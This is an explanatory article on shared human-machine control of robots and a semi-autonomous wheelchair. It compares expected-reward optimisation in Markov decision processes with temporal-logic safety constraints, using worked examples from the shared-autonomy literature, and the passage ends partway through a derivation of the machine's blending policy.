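# Expected reward and safety constraints in Markov decision processes with human operators

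## What the dispute is about

In shared control, a person's commands and a machine's commands jointly determine what a robot or vehicle does. Engineers often describe such a system as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and fixed probabilities for what comes next. They then typically look for the machine behaviour with the highest expected reward, meaning the best average score over all possible outcomes. Researchers in formal methods, the field of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, object that a high average may guarantee neither safety nor performance when a human operator is involved. They instead state the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for how events must unfold over time.

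The objection appears in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), whose main example is a semi-autonomous wheelchair. The user steers towards the exit of a room while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves about at random. The user may misjudge where the vacuum cleaner is going, and an imperfect interface, such as one that reads brain signals, may distort the user's commands. So the wheelchair also has a program that issues its own commands, and the wheels follow a blend of the user's commands and the program's.

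### The model and its rewards

An MDP has a set of states s, each containing everything that affects what happens next. For the wheelchair in a room of square cells, a state consists of the positions of the wheelchair and the vacuum cleaner. The actions a are the moves left, right, up and down. For each state and action, the model has a probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state will be s'. In the simulation that Cubuktepe and colleagues built, the wheelchair goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and drifts into each of two adjacent cells with probability 0.15. If it would hit a wall, it stays where it is. The probabilities also account for the vacuum cleaner's random moves. A room of eight by eight cells with one moving obstacle has 2,304 states.

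A policy π (Cubuktepe and colleagues say "strategy") gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Some requirements need a policy that also depends on the history. Once the designer chooses a policy, no choices remain, and the wheelchair moves from s to s' with probability Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a).

The reward is a number for each step, for example 1 for arriving at the exit and −10 for a crash. There are three common ways to turn the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on along a run into one score for the policy. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out all of them:

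- total reward: the limit, as T grows, of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)]
- discounted reward: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with a discount factor γ of at least 0 and less than 1
- long-run average reward: the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)]

E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy can produce, each weighted by its probability.

These criteria can disagree about which policy is best. Total reward suits a single trip to the exit, but for a robot that patrols forever it can be infinite, and then it no longer ranks policies. Discounting keeps the sum finite and makes the wheelchair hurry. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.60 at step 10 and 0.36 at step 20. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a crash far in the future by the same proportion. The long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens only once, including a crash penalty.

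The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the run continues after each step. If an outside event, such as a person shutting the robot down, ends the run with probability 1 − γ at every step, the expected total reward up to that moment equals the discounted reward. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that this may be inaccurate where the ending depends on states or actions. People usually switch a robot off because of what it is doing, so a constant γ is a poor model of their behavior.

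### Where the person comes in

Suppose the machine chooses a. The human issues a command u with probability h(u|s,a), and a rule c combines the two into a joint command c(a,u). The next state is then s' with probability

P_h(s'|s,a) = Σᵤ h(u|s,a) · P(s'|s, c(a,u)).

Suppose that, near the vacuum cleaner, the machine's command leads to a crash with probability 0.02, the user's preferred command leads to one with probability 0.30, and the user overrides the machine one time in five. The probability of a crash is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076, almost four times what a planner would calculate if it left out the user.

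As long as h stays fixed, P_h is an ordinary table of transition probabilities. The person becomes part of the environment, as the vacuum cleaner already is, and the whole theory of MDPs still applies. So a human's presence alone does not rule out using expected reward. The difficulty is that nobody knows h exactly, and that h no longer depends only on s and a if the person tires, learns or adapts to the help.

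A simple choice of h comes from research on advice. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023), the human takes the machine's advice a in state s with probability θ(s,a) and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, use a single number θ for all states, so that the policy in force is

θ · π_machine + (1 − θ) · π_human.

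They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. They also prove that a planner who assumes perfect compliance can do arbitrarily badly even if people rarely deviate, worse than either the algorithm alone or the people without it. Their remedy still maximises expected reward. They include θ in the model and optimise the policy that results from the mixture, a problem that reduces to an ordinary MDP.

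The wheelchair's blending rule has the same form. In state s, the joint policy gives weight b(s) to the human's policy and 1 − b(s) to the program's. The rule blends probabilities because single commands such as "up" and "right" can't be sensibly averaged, but probability distributions over moves always can. In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016), an earlier paper on the wheelchair, the weight depends on factors such as the human's confidence and how much information the program has. The designer sets b(s) but has to find out θ, which is a fact about how people behave.

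In both the wheelchair and the advice models, the person shares control, and their commands help determine each move. Control can also pass back and forth. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) considers a system that switches between operator and machine, and trades off the probability of completing the task against the effort required of the operator.

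A person can instead be an overseer, who lets the machine act and steps in when something looks dangerous, like an attendant walking behind the wheelchair with a stop button. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this with a function that gives the probability of each action actually happening, given the state and the machine's policy. Unlike h(u|s,a), their function can depend on the whole policy, so it covers an overseer who inspects how the machine makes its choices as well as one who watches single moves. The machine can also oversee the person. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, discuss a driver-support system that alerts an inattentive driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. Their analysis uses no probabilities for the driver. They require a controller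 that stays safe whatever the driver does within a modelled range of behaviour, and the guarantee holds only if the real driver stays within that range.

The dispute also involves the person who writes down the system's objective, usually an engineer who will never operate it. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, notes that it is hard to find a reward function that captures a high-level goal accurately, and that a careless one leads to undesirable policies. This problem is separate from the operator's unpredictability, though the two are easily confused because both are human difficulties. Even a perfect solution to one would not help solve the other.

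### Requirements in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false in each state. The wheelchair needs only two. "Target" is true when the wheelchair is at the exit, and "crash" is true when it shares a cell with the vacuum cleaner. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and operators for time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ means that it holds eventually, G φ means that it holds always, and φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does.

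The wheelchair's requirement is ¬crash U target. A run satisfies it if the wheelchair reaches the exit and no crash occurs before then. This is more precise than "get there safely". A wheelchair that waits forever in a safe corner violates the formula because it never arrives, although it would satisfy G ¬crash. A crash after arrival does not affect whether the run satisfies the formula.

Longer formulas can describe tasks that never end. GF kitchen means that the robot keeps coming back to the kitchen, and G(request ⇒ F response) means that a response follows every request. The order of the symbols matters. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, write the requirement that a robot avoid an epoxy floor as ¬G epoxy. Taken literally, this only forbids the robot from being on the epoxy the whole time. The formula for never being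 on it is G ¬epoxy. Formulas are attractive mainly because they are precise, but precision does not ensure that the author has written the right one.

To compute with a formula, researchers translate it into an automaton, a device with finitely many memory states that updates its state at each step according to which propositions are true. For ¬crash U target, three memory states suffice. The automaton starts in "under way" and moves to "arrived" when target becomes true, or to "crashed" if a crash comes first. It never leaves "arrived" or "crashed". Tasks without an end need a subtler test of success, for instance that the automaton passes through certain memory states infinitely often. For MDPs the automaton must in general be deterministic, which means that each memory state and input lead to exactly one next memory state. Tumova and colleagues note that the size of the usual deterministic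 type can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The product MDP combines the original model with the automaton, so its states are pairs (s,q) of a state and a memory state. Under action a, the pair (s,q) moves to (s',q') with probability P(s'|s,a) if the propositions true in s' take the automaton from q to q', and with probability 0 otherwise. The room of eight by eight cells has at most 3 × 2,304 = 6,912 such pairs. Because each pair records progress on the task, a policy that depends only on the current pair is equivalent to a finite-memory policy in the original MDP.

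The satisfaction probability is the probability that a run under the policy satisfies the formula. It is the same in the product MDP as in the original, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) explains, but it is easier to compute in the product. For the wheelchair, it is the probability of ever reaching a pair whose memory state is "arrived". For formulas about endless tasks, it is the probability of reaching a group of pairs where the policy can stay forever while passing the automaton's test.

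*SpecRLBench* (2026), a set of test problems for learning from formulas, writes the satisfaction probability as the expected value of a score that is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if not. Formal-methods researchers therefore still use expected values, but their score applies to the whole run, while a reward function assigns a number at each step. It takes some mathematics to determine when one can replace the other.

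### A formula as an objective, a formula as a constraint

A small MDP in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the wheelchair study, shows two quite different uses of a formula. From the start, action a leads to the middle state with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.4. From there, action c reaches the target with probability 0.6 and action d with probability 0.4. Every failure ends in a dead end. Always taking a and c reaches the target with probability 0.36, always taking b and d with probability 0.16, and tossing a fair coin in both states with probability 0.25.

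Used as an objective, the formula "eventually target" calls for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, which is a and then c. Used as a constraint, it comes with a threshold β, and every policy with a satisfaction probability of at least β is acceptable. The designer is then free to optimise something else. Let β be 0.30, and let the human be the one who tosses the coin. The wheelchair study aims to change the human's policy as little as possible:

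minimise, over policies π, the largest difference |π(a|s) − π_human(a|s)|, subject to a satisfaction probability of at least β.

Raising the probabilities of a and c from 0.5 to about 0.74 each is enough here, since (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.74)² is about 0.30. Maximizing the same formula as an objective would push both probabilities to 1 and leave the human no say.

The two approaches also differ when no policy can meet the threshold. If β were 0.5, the constrained problem would have no solution, and the designer would learn that no policy is good enough. Maximisation would still return a and c, with a success rate of 0.36, and the designer could recognise this as inadequate only by comparing it with a standard, which reintroduces a threshold. However, a threshold requires only the success rate it sets. In the main run of the wheelchair experiments, β was 0.7, so a policy could fail in three runs out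 of ten and still count as correct.

Temporal logic formulas have long been used both as constraints and as objectives, and the literature does not always distinguish the two uses. Tumova and colleagues do, calling them "constrained optimization" and "optimal satisfaction". In *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) used the strict form of the constraint, which requires the formula to hold with probability 1. Among the policies that achieve this, they look for one with a low expected cost between completed rounds of a repeated task. Work on learning tends to treat the formula as an objective. Shao maximises the probability of satisfying it, and so does *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). A system that maximises this probability has a requirement in temporal logic but no guaranteed level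 of safety, and an argument for thresholds does not automatically support it.

### The claim and the three views

Cubuktepe and colleagues write that formulations which maximise expected reward "may not be sufficient to ensure safety or performance guarantees" in a task with a human operator. They kept the sentence in the journal version. They offer it as motivation and do not prove it. The one result they cite for it, by Hahn and colleagues in 2019, is that rewards cannot capture temporal logic requirements in general. That result holds whether or not a human is involved. A human operator adds an uncertain h and a wish to stay in control that competes with the task. The remark therefore combines at least two claims, one about what rewards can express and one about the effect of a human operator, and someone could accept either without the other.

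There are three main views on what to do instead, if anything.

One view is that a well-chosen reward is enough. It draws on the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Dewanto and Gallagher connect this hypothesis with the total-reward criterion. Someone who holds this view would include the passenger in P_h and the crash in the reward, and would regard a bad outcome as a sign that either P_h or the reward was wrong.

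The wheelchair study argues that requirements should be written in temporal logic, with an explicit threshold. The designer specifies what must happen and how reliably, and an algorithm either finds a policy that provably meets the requirements in the model or shows that none exists.

A third group keeps the reward but limits its role. In a constrained MDP, the policy maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the expected number of crashes, below a limit. Others rank the goals and use reward only to choose among policies that are equally good on safety. A constrained MDP can also include requirements written as temporal logic formulas. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and trains the policy with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

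These camps disagree partly about mathematics, specifically what rewards can express and what a system can learn with a guarantee. They also disagree about how well anyone can model a human operator and whether engineers make fewer mistakes writing rewards or formulas.

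## The case that a well-chosen reward is enough

This view rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes the bolder claim that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities emerge when a capable learner maximises even a simple reward in a rich environment. The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can represent, whereas this claim concerns what a system learns while pursuing one. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the last. It learned to play safe when ahead, though nobody rewarded it for caution. By the same reasoning, a wheelchair program rewarded only for safe arrival would learn to keep away from the vacuum cleaner.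 But the paper gives no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and a Go program, unlike a wheelchair program, can lose practice games without hurting anyone. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), objects that a single number deals poorly with conflicting objectives and makes harmful outcomes more likely.

### When a reward exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a reward can represent. They start from histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and from lotteries over histories, such as a 99% chance of a quick trip and a 1% chance of a crash. A goal is a ranking of lotteries. The ranking may belong to a designer who sees more than the machine does. A reward exists if the ranking satisfies five axioms:

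- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or finds them equally good. "I can't compare them" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two lotteries does not change which is better. A designer who prefers a short bumpy trip to a long smooth one still prefers it if a coin toss may cancel the trip.
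- Continuity: if a quick trip beats a slow trip and a slow trip beats a crash, some mixture of quick trip and crash is exactly as good as the slow trip. A designer who would accept no chance of a crash, however small, for any gain in speed breaks this axiom.
- Temporal γ-indifference: each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and putting t in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t).

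The last axiom depends on strength of preference, which Bowling and colleagues measure with coin tosses to avoid assuming numbers from the start. A is better than B by as much as C is better than D if a fair coin toss between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. A ranking satisfies them exactly when every history h has a utility u(h) such that better lotteries have higher expected utility. That already yields a reward of a sort, since each step can pay the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth axiom, it depends only on the current step:

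u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h. The proof is short. Give the empty history utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Now compare h with the empty history. Without t in front, the difference in utility is u(h). With t in front, it is u(t·h) − r(t), and by the fifth axiom this equals γ(t) · u(h).

Applying the formula repeatedly gives a sum of rewards. This sum is the total reward if γ(t) is always 1, and the discounted reward if γ(t) is a constant below 1. If γ(t) is 0, the run ends, because later rewards don't count. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that every ranking produced by such a reward satisfies all five axioms.

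Given this theorem, anyone who says that no such reward captures a goal has to name the axiom that the goal breaks and defend breaking it. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept the theorem but argue that completeness and independence fail for living organisms. A cap on the expected number of crashes can break both independence and continuity. David Abel, who helped prove the theorem, later listed the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024). Preferences that depend on earlier events can break the fifth axiom, but giving the reward a memory often fixes this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward without memory, although efficient algorithms can decide whether a given task has one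 and, if so, construct it.

As Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, the theorem also depends on how a ranking of lotteries is turned into a ranking of policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if it produces a lottery at least as good at every run length beyond some point. This is a natural choice, but there are others.

Knowing that a suitable reward exists also doesn't tell an engineer what it is. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward and the discounts from a person's comparisons. For the eight-by-eight room, with 2,304 states and four moves, it would have to sort more than 18,000 short histories and find a break-even probability for each. Most of the comparisons would be ties, but no engineer is going to answer them all, so in practice engineers guess the numbers and see what happens.

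### Safe arrival as an expected reward

For the wheelchair's own requirement, ¬crash U target, nobody has to guess. Pay 1 when the wheelchair reaches the exit and 0 at every other step. End the run at the exit or at a crash, and do not discount. A run that reaches the exit without crashing collects exactly 1. A run that crashes first collects 0, as does one that wanders forever. If p is the probability of safe arrival under some policy, its expected reward is

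E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] = 1 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = p.

Expected reward and satisfaction probability are therefore equal for every policy. In the notation of Bowling and colleagues, γ(t) is 1 for ordinary moves and 0 for the step that ends the run. Their rule for comparing policies also adds a sensible tie-break. If two policies have the same p, but one is more likely to have arrived by step n for every large enough n, that one ranks higher.

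A planner can find the best policy by solving the standard equation for values,

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P_h(s'|s,a) · V(s'),

where the sum runs over the next states s', V is 1 at the exit and V is 0 at a crash. P_h already includes the human's commands. The equation can have several solutions. In a corner where the wheelchair can sit forever, for example, staying put gives only V = V, which is true of any number. The correct solution is the smallest one without negative values. In the small MDP with actions a, b, c and d, the middle state has value 0.6 and the start has value 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the satisfaction probability found earlier.

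This answers part of the objection that Cubuktepe and colleagues raise. If the value at the start is 0.93, the best policy arrives safely with probability 0.93 in the model. A program that starts from the formula solves the same problem and returns the same number. A policy can meet a threshold β exactly when the value at the start is at least β. If the designer chooses this reward, expected reward gives as firm a guarantee for this requirement as temporal logic does. The construction works because ending the run replaces the automaton's memory. Requirements about the order of several events need a reward with its own memory, and with a discount factor below 1, the value no longer equals the probability of arriving safely.

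### What a large crash penalty costs

Designers usually want more than safe arrival. They may also want a short trip, a smooth ride and a wheelchair that follows the user's commands. One common way to put safety first while keeping a single reward is to subtract a penalty C for a crash, large enough to outweigh everything else. Let R be a policy's expected reward from all other sources and q its crash probability, so that its score is R − C · q. A safer policy 1 then beats a riskier policy 2 exactly when

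C · (q₂ − q₁) > R₂ − R₁.

Suppose that no two policies differ by more than 10 in R, and that any two different crash probabilities are at least 0.001 apart. In the worst case, the riskier policy gains the full 10 for an extra crash probability of 0.001. The penalty must exceed 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 to outweigh that gain. Any penalty above 10,000 ranks these policies by crash probability first and by other reward second.

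In any given finite MDP where the other rewards stay bounded, a large enough crash penalty ensures that the highest-scoring policy minimizes the probability of a crash. Some policy that fixes one action for each state always attains the highest score. There are only finitely many such policies, so there is a smallest nonzero gap between their crash probabilities, and the penalty can be set high enough for that gap to outweigh any difference in the other rewards.

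That number is hard to find. The designer can often bound the 10 from the reward function, but the 0.001 depends on every transition probability, including those that describe the human. The eight-by-eight room allows 4^2304 policies of this kind, a number with almost 1,400 digits, and some of them may differ in crash probability by far less than 0.001. If the smallest gap is 0.00001 instead, the penalty has to exceed a million. With a penalty of 10,000, the machine would accept one extra crash in 100,000 trips for any gain above 0.1.

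A very large crash penalty, chosen for safety, can keep the wheelchair from moving at all. Suppose that arriving is worth 10, that every route carries a crash probability of at least 0.001, and that nothing ever hits a wheelchair parked in the corner. If the crash penalty is C, the expected reward for setting off is at most 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × C, which is negative once C exceeds 9,990, so the wheelchair stays parked. An advocate of rewards would reply that this is what putting crashes above everything else means. A designer who dislikes this result does accept some risk for the sake of the trip, and should say how much.

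Large penalties also make learning harder. With C = 10,000 and a crash probability of 0.001, the penalty averages 10 per run, but its standard deviation is about 316. Estimating that average with a standard error of 1 takes about 100,000 runs.

### Helping a user whose goal is unknown

Safe arrival at a known exit is an easy case because the designer knows what the user wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applies the same approach to a robot arm whose user wants one of several objects on a table, where the robot is not told which. The robot minimises expected cost, which is the same as maximising expected reward when reward is the negative of cost.

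The robot keeps a probability b(g) for each goal g the user may have, and repeats three steps:

1. It observes the user's command u at the arm's current position x. For each goal it has a model of how likely that command is, p(u|x,g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x,u)). Here Q_g(x,u) is the cost of making the command and then continuing towards g, and V_g(x) is a scaling term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Users mostly make efficient moves in this model, but not always. A command that costs 1 more is less likely by a factor of about 2.7.
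2. It updates the goal probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each b(g) by p(u|x,g) and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Only the user's commands count as evidence. If the arm's own movement counted too, helping towards the cup would make the robot more confident that the user wanted the cup.
3. It averages the remaining cost of each possible action a over the goals, Q(b,a,u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x,a,u), and moves in the direction that lowers this average.

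Suppose the user wants either the cup or the block, each with probability 0.5. Moving forward leaves a cost of 4 for either object, while moving left leaves 3 for the cup and 6 for the block. The expected cost is 4 for forward and 4.5 for left, so the arm moves forward, which helps the user reach either object. The user then pushes the joystick left. Someone who wants the cup does this with probability 0.6, and someone who wants the block does it with probability 0.2. The probability that the user wants the cup therefore rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If the costs have not changed, the expected cost of left is now 3.75, and the arm moves left.

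The word "hindsight" refers to a shortcut in the third step. Because the goal is hidden, the exact problem is a partially observable MDP, which is generally intractable to solve. Javdani and colleagues therefore calculate as if the robot will learn the goal right after its next action. As a result, the robot never acts just to find out what the user wants, but it rarely needs to, since the user keeps issuing commands. In the experiments, the planner also assumes that the user will stop steering and the robot will finish alone, which makes its cost estimates less sensitive to errors in the user model.

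For their first user study, Javdani and colleagues recruited ten people who had experience in robotics but had never used the system. Each person steered the arm with two joysticks and picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each of two methods. Half began with the hindsight method and half with blending, which guesses the single most likely goal and offers no help until the arm is fairly close to a target. People were faster with the hindsight method (p = 0.006, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good). They also moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

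Participants did not like the hindsight method more than blending. Their average rating was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred the hindsight method), with 4 as neutral. With ten people this was not statistically significant, but it went against what Javdani and colleagues had expected. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own". People who preferred the hindsight method often let the robot do most of the work, while those who preferred blending often steered against it.

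The cost function did include a penalty for departing from the user's command. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) note in a longer journal version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, that under their approximation this penalty makes the robot carry out the command and add its own correction. The penalty therefore preserved the command but did not reduce the robot's contribution, which some users objected to.

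The journal version adds a harder task, in which people used a small joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. The analysis covers 22 of the 23 people recruited, with five attempts per method. This time people ranked the hindsight method above blending (p = 0.006), although they still felt less in control with it (p < 0.001). They succeeded more often with it than with blending or no help. Blending gave help only 31% of the time, and the hard part, turning the fork downwards, came at the start. A fully automatic robot was fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one person complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted".

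The two studies show that minimising expected cost can work when a real person is at the controls and the goal is unknown. They provide less evidence about safety, because the cost function had no term for collisions and, in the grasping study, the researchers discarded failed grasps and had people repeat them.

### The person as one more source of chance

The general reply to the objection about human operators is that they are part of the environment. Silver and colleagues define the environment as everything outside the decision-making program, including other agents and people. So if the human model h is correct, the policy with the highest expected reward under P_h is the best one for that user.

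Silver and colleagues add that planning around how people actually behave can work better than preparing for the worst. If a driver almost always brakes after a warning, for instance, the planner can often just give the warning, whereas a controller built for the worst case has to ignore that tendency and be ready to brake every time. The drawback is that a driver will occasionally not react, and how much that matters depends on the reward.

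The reply depends, first, on h being accurate for the rare commands that cause crashes as well as for the common ones. In the earlier example, the crash probability is 0.076 if the user overrides the machine one time in five. If the user actually overrides it half the time, the probability is 0.16, and the optimisation would not reveal the error in h.

The state must also include whatever the person's behaviour depends on, such as their goal, tiredness or trust in the machine. Javdani and colleagues include the goal, but they assume that it never changes and that users steer as if the robot were not helping. Some participants clearly adjusted to the help, but people were still faster on average, so the method worked in a tabletop task despite that error. Silver and colleagues would treat such adaptation as a dependence on history, like a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt. In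 principle this covers people who learn or change their minds, but it makes the model much larger, and someone has to estimate it from data about real people.

The reward also has to include what the person wants from sharing control. After the grasping study, Javdani and colleagues proposed finding out what bothered users, changing the cost function to avoid it, and learning separate costs for different people. An advocate of rewards can reasonably call this an ordinary correction, but the designers discovered that they might need it only after people had used the robot and answered a survey.

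## The case for temporal logic requirements in shared control

Cubuktepe and colleagues look for the joint policy that meets the threshold β while staying as close as possible to what the user already does. If the user's own steering already meets the threshold, the machine changes nothing. The designer doesn't have to specify how many more crashes to accept in exchange for more user control, although choosing β settles much the same question.

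The idea grew out of two earlier designs. In one, the operator and the machine take turns. The other blends their commands.

### Taking turns and blending

Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu combine three models in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*. Two give the transition probabilities, one under machine control and the other under operator control. The third describes the operator's attention, which can be low, moderate or high, with costs of 1, 5 and 10 respectively. The machine can request more attention, and the operator can take over only when attention is high. In the main example, a robot crosses a grid with four kinds of ground. On pavement, the operator and the machine both reach the intended cell with probability 0.95. On sand, the probability is 0.80 for the operator and only 0.65 for the machine, so the operator's help makes more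 difference there.

Fu and Topcu compute Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no other policy raises the chance of success without requiring more effort, or reduces effort without lowering the chance of success. In a smaller example, a robot arm has to put a small and a large object into a box. The machine succeeds with the small object 85% of the time and with the large one 50% of the time, while the operator succeeds 95% and 75% of the time. With a weight of 0.8 on success and 0.2 on effort, the machine starts on the small object while signaling the operator to pay attention. An attentive operator then handles the large object. If only the small object is left, the operator tries it once while the machine signals that less attention is needed, and the machine takes over if that attempt fails.

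This approach has no threshold. Fu and Topcu discount both scores in order to combine them, so the task score is an expected discounted reward, with a reward of 1 on success. This score can rank a fast but risky policy above a slow one that is certain to succeed. With the arm's discount factor of 0.98, certain success after 50 steps scores 0.36, while a 50% chance of success after 10 steps scores 0.41. The grid example also has a slip in its formula. The robot should avoid all obstacles, but it can satisfy the printed GF ¬unsafe by repeatedly returning to safe cells, even if it hits obstacles in between. G ¬unsafe would express the intended requirement.

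Cubuktepe and colleagues prefer blending because people usually want to keep as much control as they can, and switching temporarily takes all of it away. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa had formalised blending for robots some years earlier, as *SAPS* (2026) notes. Switching is the special case of blending in which the human's weight b(s) is always 0 or 1. The two are more alike than they sound for moves on a grid, where giving the human's policy a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as tossing a fair coin at each step to choose between the user's command and the machine's.

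Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu first set up the minimal-change problem for blending in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*. The unknowns are the machine's policy, the joint policy and the probability of success from each state. The probability of success depends on the chance of each action multiplied by the chance of success afterwards. Both are unknown, so their product makes the problem nonlinear, and the solver could handle only very small examples.

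They therefore used a greedy repair. It starts from the Markov chain that results when the human's policy fills in all the model's choices, and changes the transition probabilities bit by bit. After each change, a model checker, a program that calculates satisfaction probabilities exactly, tests whether the chain meets the requirement. Once it does, the success probabilities are known and the remaining equations are linear. The resulting policy meets the requirement but may depart from the human's policy more than necessary.

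### Finding the closest acceptable policy

The newer method repairs the user's policy, so it needs that policy first. Nobody can write down their own action probabilities for 2,304 states, so Cubuktepe and colleagues had people steer in a simulation and inferred a policy from their commands. Although the researchers doubt whether rewards are sufficient, they used a cost function to describe the user. Their technique, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the person is trying to keep some unknown cost low. The cost is a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the obstacle and the distance to the exit, and a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. The algorithm picks the weights that make the recorded paths most likely, then uses them to calculate action probabilities for every state, including states that the person never visited.

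The next step is to make the largest change to any of these action probabilities as small as β allows. To avoid the products of unknowns, Cubuktepe and colleagues work with occupancy measures. The occupancy measure x(s,a) is the expected number of times that the wheelchair takes action a in state s over a whole run. Write x(s) for the sum of x(s,a) over all actions, which is the expected number of visits to s. Every visit needs an arrival, so for each state outside the target

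x(s) = start(s) + Σ P(s|s',a') · x(s',a'),

where the sum runs over all states s' outside the target and their actions a', and start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others. The same sum, taken for the target states, gives the probability of reaching the target. The policy follows by division: π(a|s) = x(s,a) / x(s).

In the small MDP with actions a, b, c and d, the human chooses each available action with probability 0.5 and reaches the target with probability 0.25, below the required 0.30. The repaired policy has x(start,a) = 0.739 and x(start,b) = 0.261, so the expected number of visits to the middle state is 0.6 × 0.739 + 0.4 × 0.261 = 0.548. These visits split into 0.405 for c and 0.143 for d, which gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.405 + 0.4 × 0.143 = 0.300 of reaching the target. Both sums multiply the unknown x values only by known transition probabilities.

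Closeness to the human takes one more condition for every state and action:

|x(s,a) − π_human(a|s) · x(s)| ≤ δ · x(s).

Dividing by x(s) shows that this limits the change in each action probability to δ. The condition reintroduces a product of two unknowns, δ and x(s), but for a fixed δ all the conditions are linear, and standard software can quickly check whether a solution exists. If a solution exists for one δ, it also exists for every larger one, so bisection can find the smallest workable δ. In the small MDP, 0.5 and 0.25 work, but 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.21875 fail, and the search converges on 0.239. Ten trials determine δ to within 0.001. Each trial takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, and Cubuktepe and colleagues prove that the method minimizes the largest change, up to the chosen precision.

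A designer can add further requirements, such as a second probability threshold or a limit κ on the expected cost Σ C(s,a) · x(s,a). Each is another linear condition.

Because the measure is the largest difference in any state, once a single state needs a change of 0.03, changes of up to 0.03 in every other state do not increase it. The user may then feel a slight pull everywhere, when one firm correction next to the vacuum cleaner might have been enough. Cubuktepe and colleagues mention an alternative that compares occupancy measures and so allows bigger changes in states that the wheelchair rarely visits. They did not ask users which they would prefer.

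Outside shared control, the search for a smallest change is also used for explanation, as in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* by Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues. According to *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025), they compute the smallest changes to a policy that would have made a desirable outcome highly probable.

### A gap in the last step

The repaired policy says how the wheelchair should behave, and the machine has to issue commands that bring this about when mixed with the user's. Solving the blending rule for the machine's policy gives

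π_machine(a|s) = (π_joint(a|s) − b(s) · π_human(a|s)) / (1 − b(s)).

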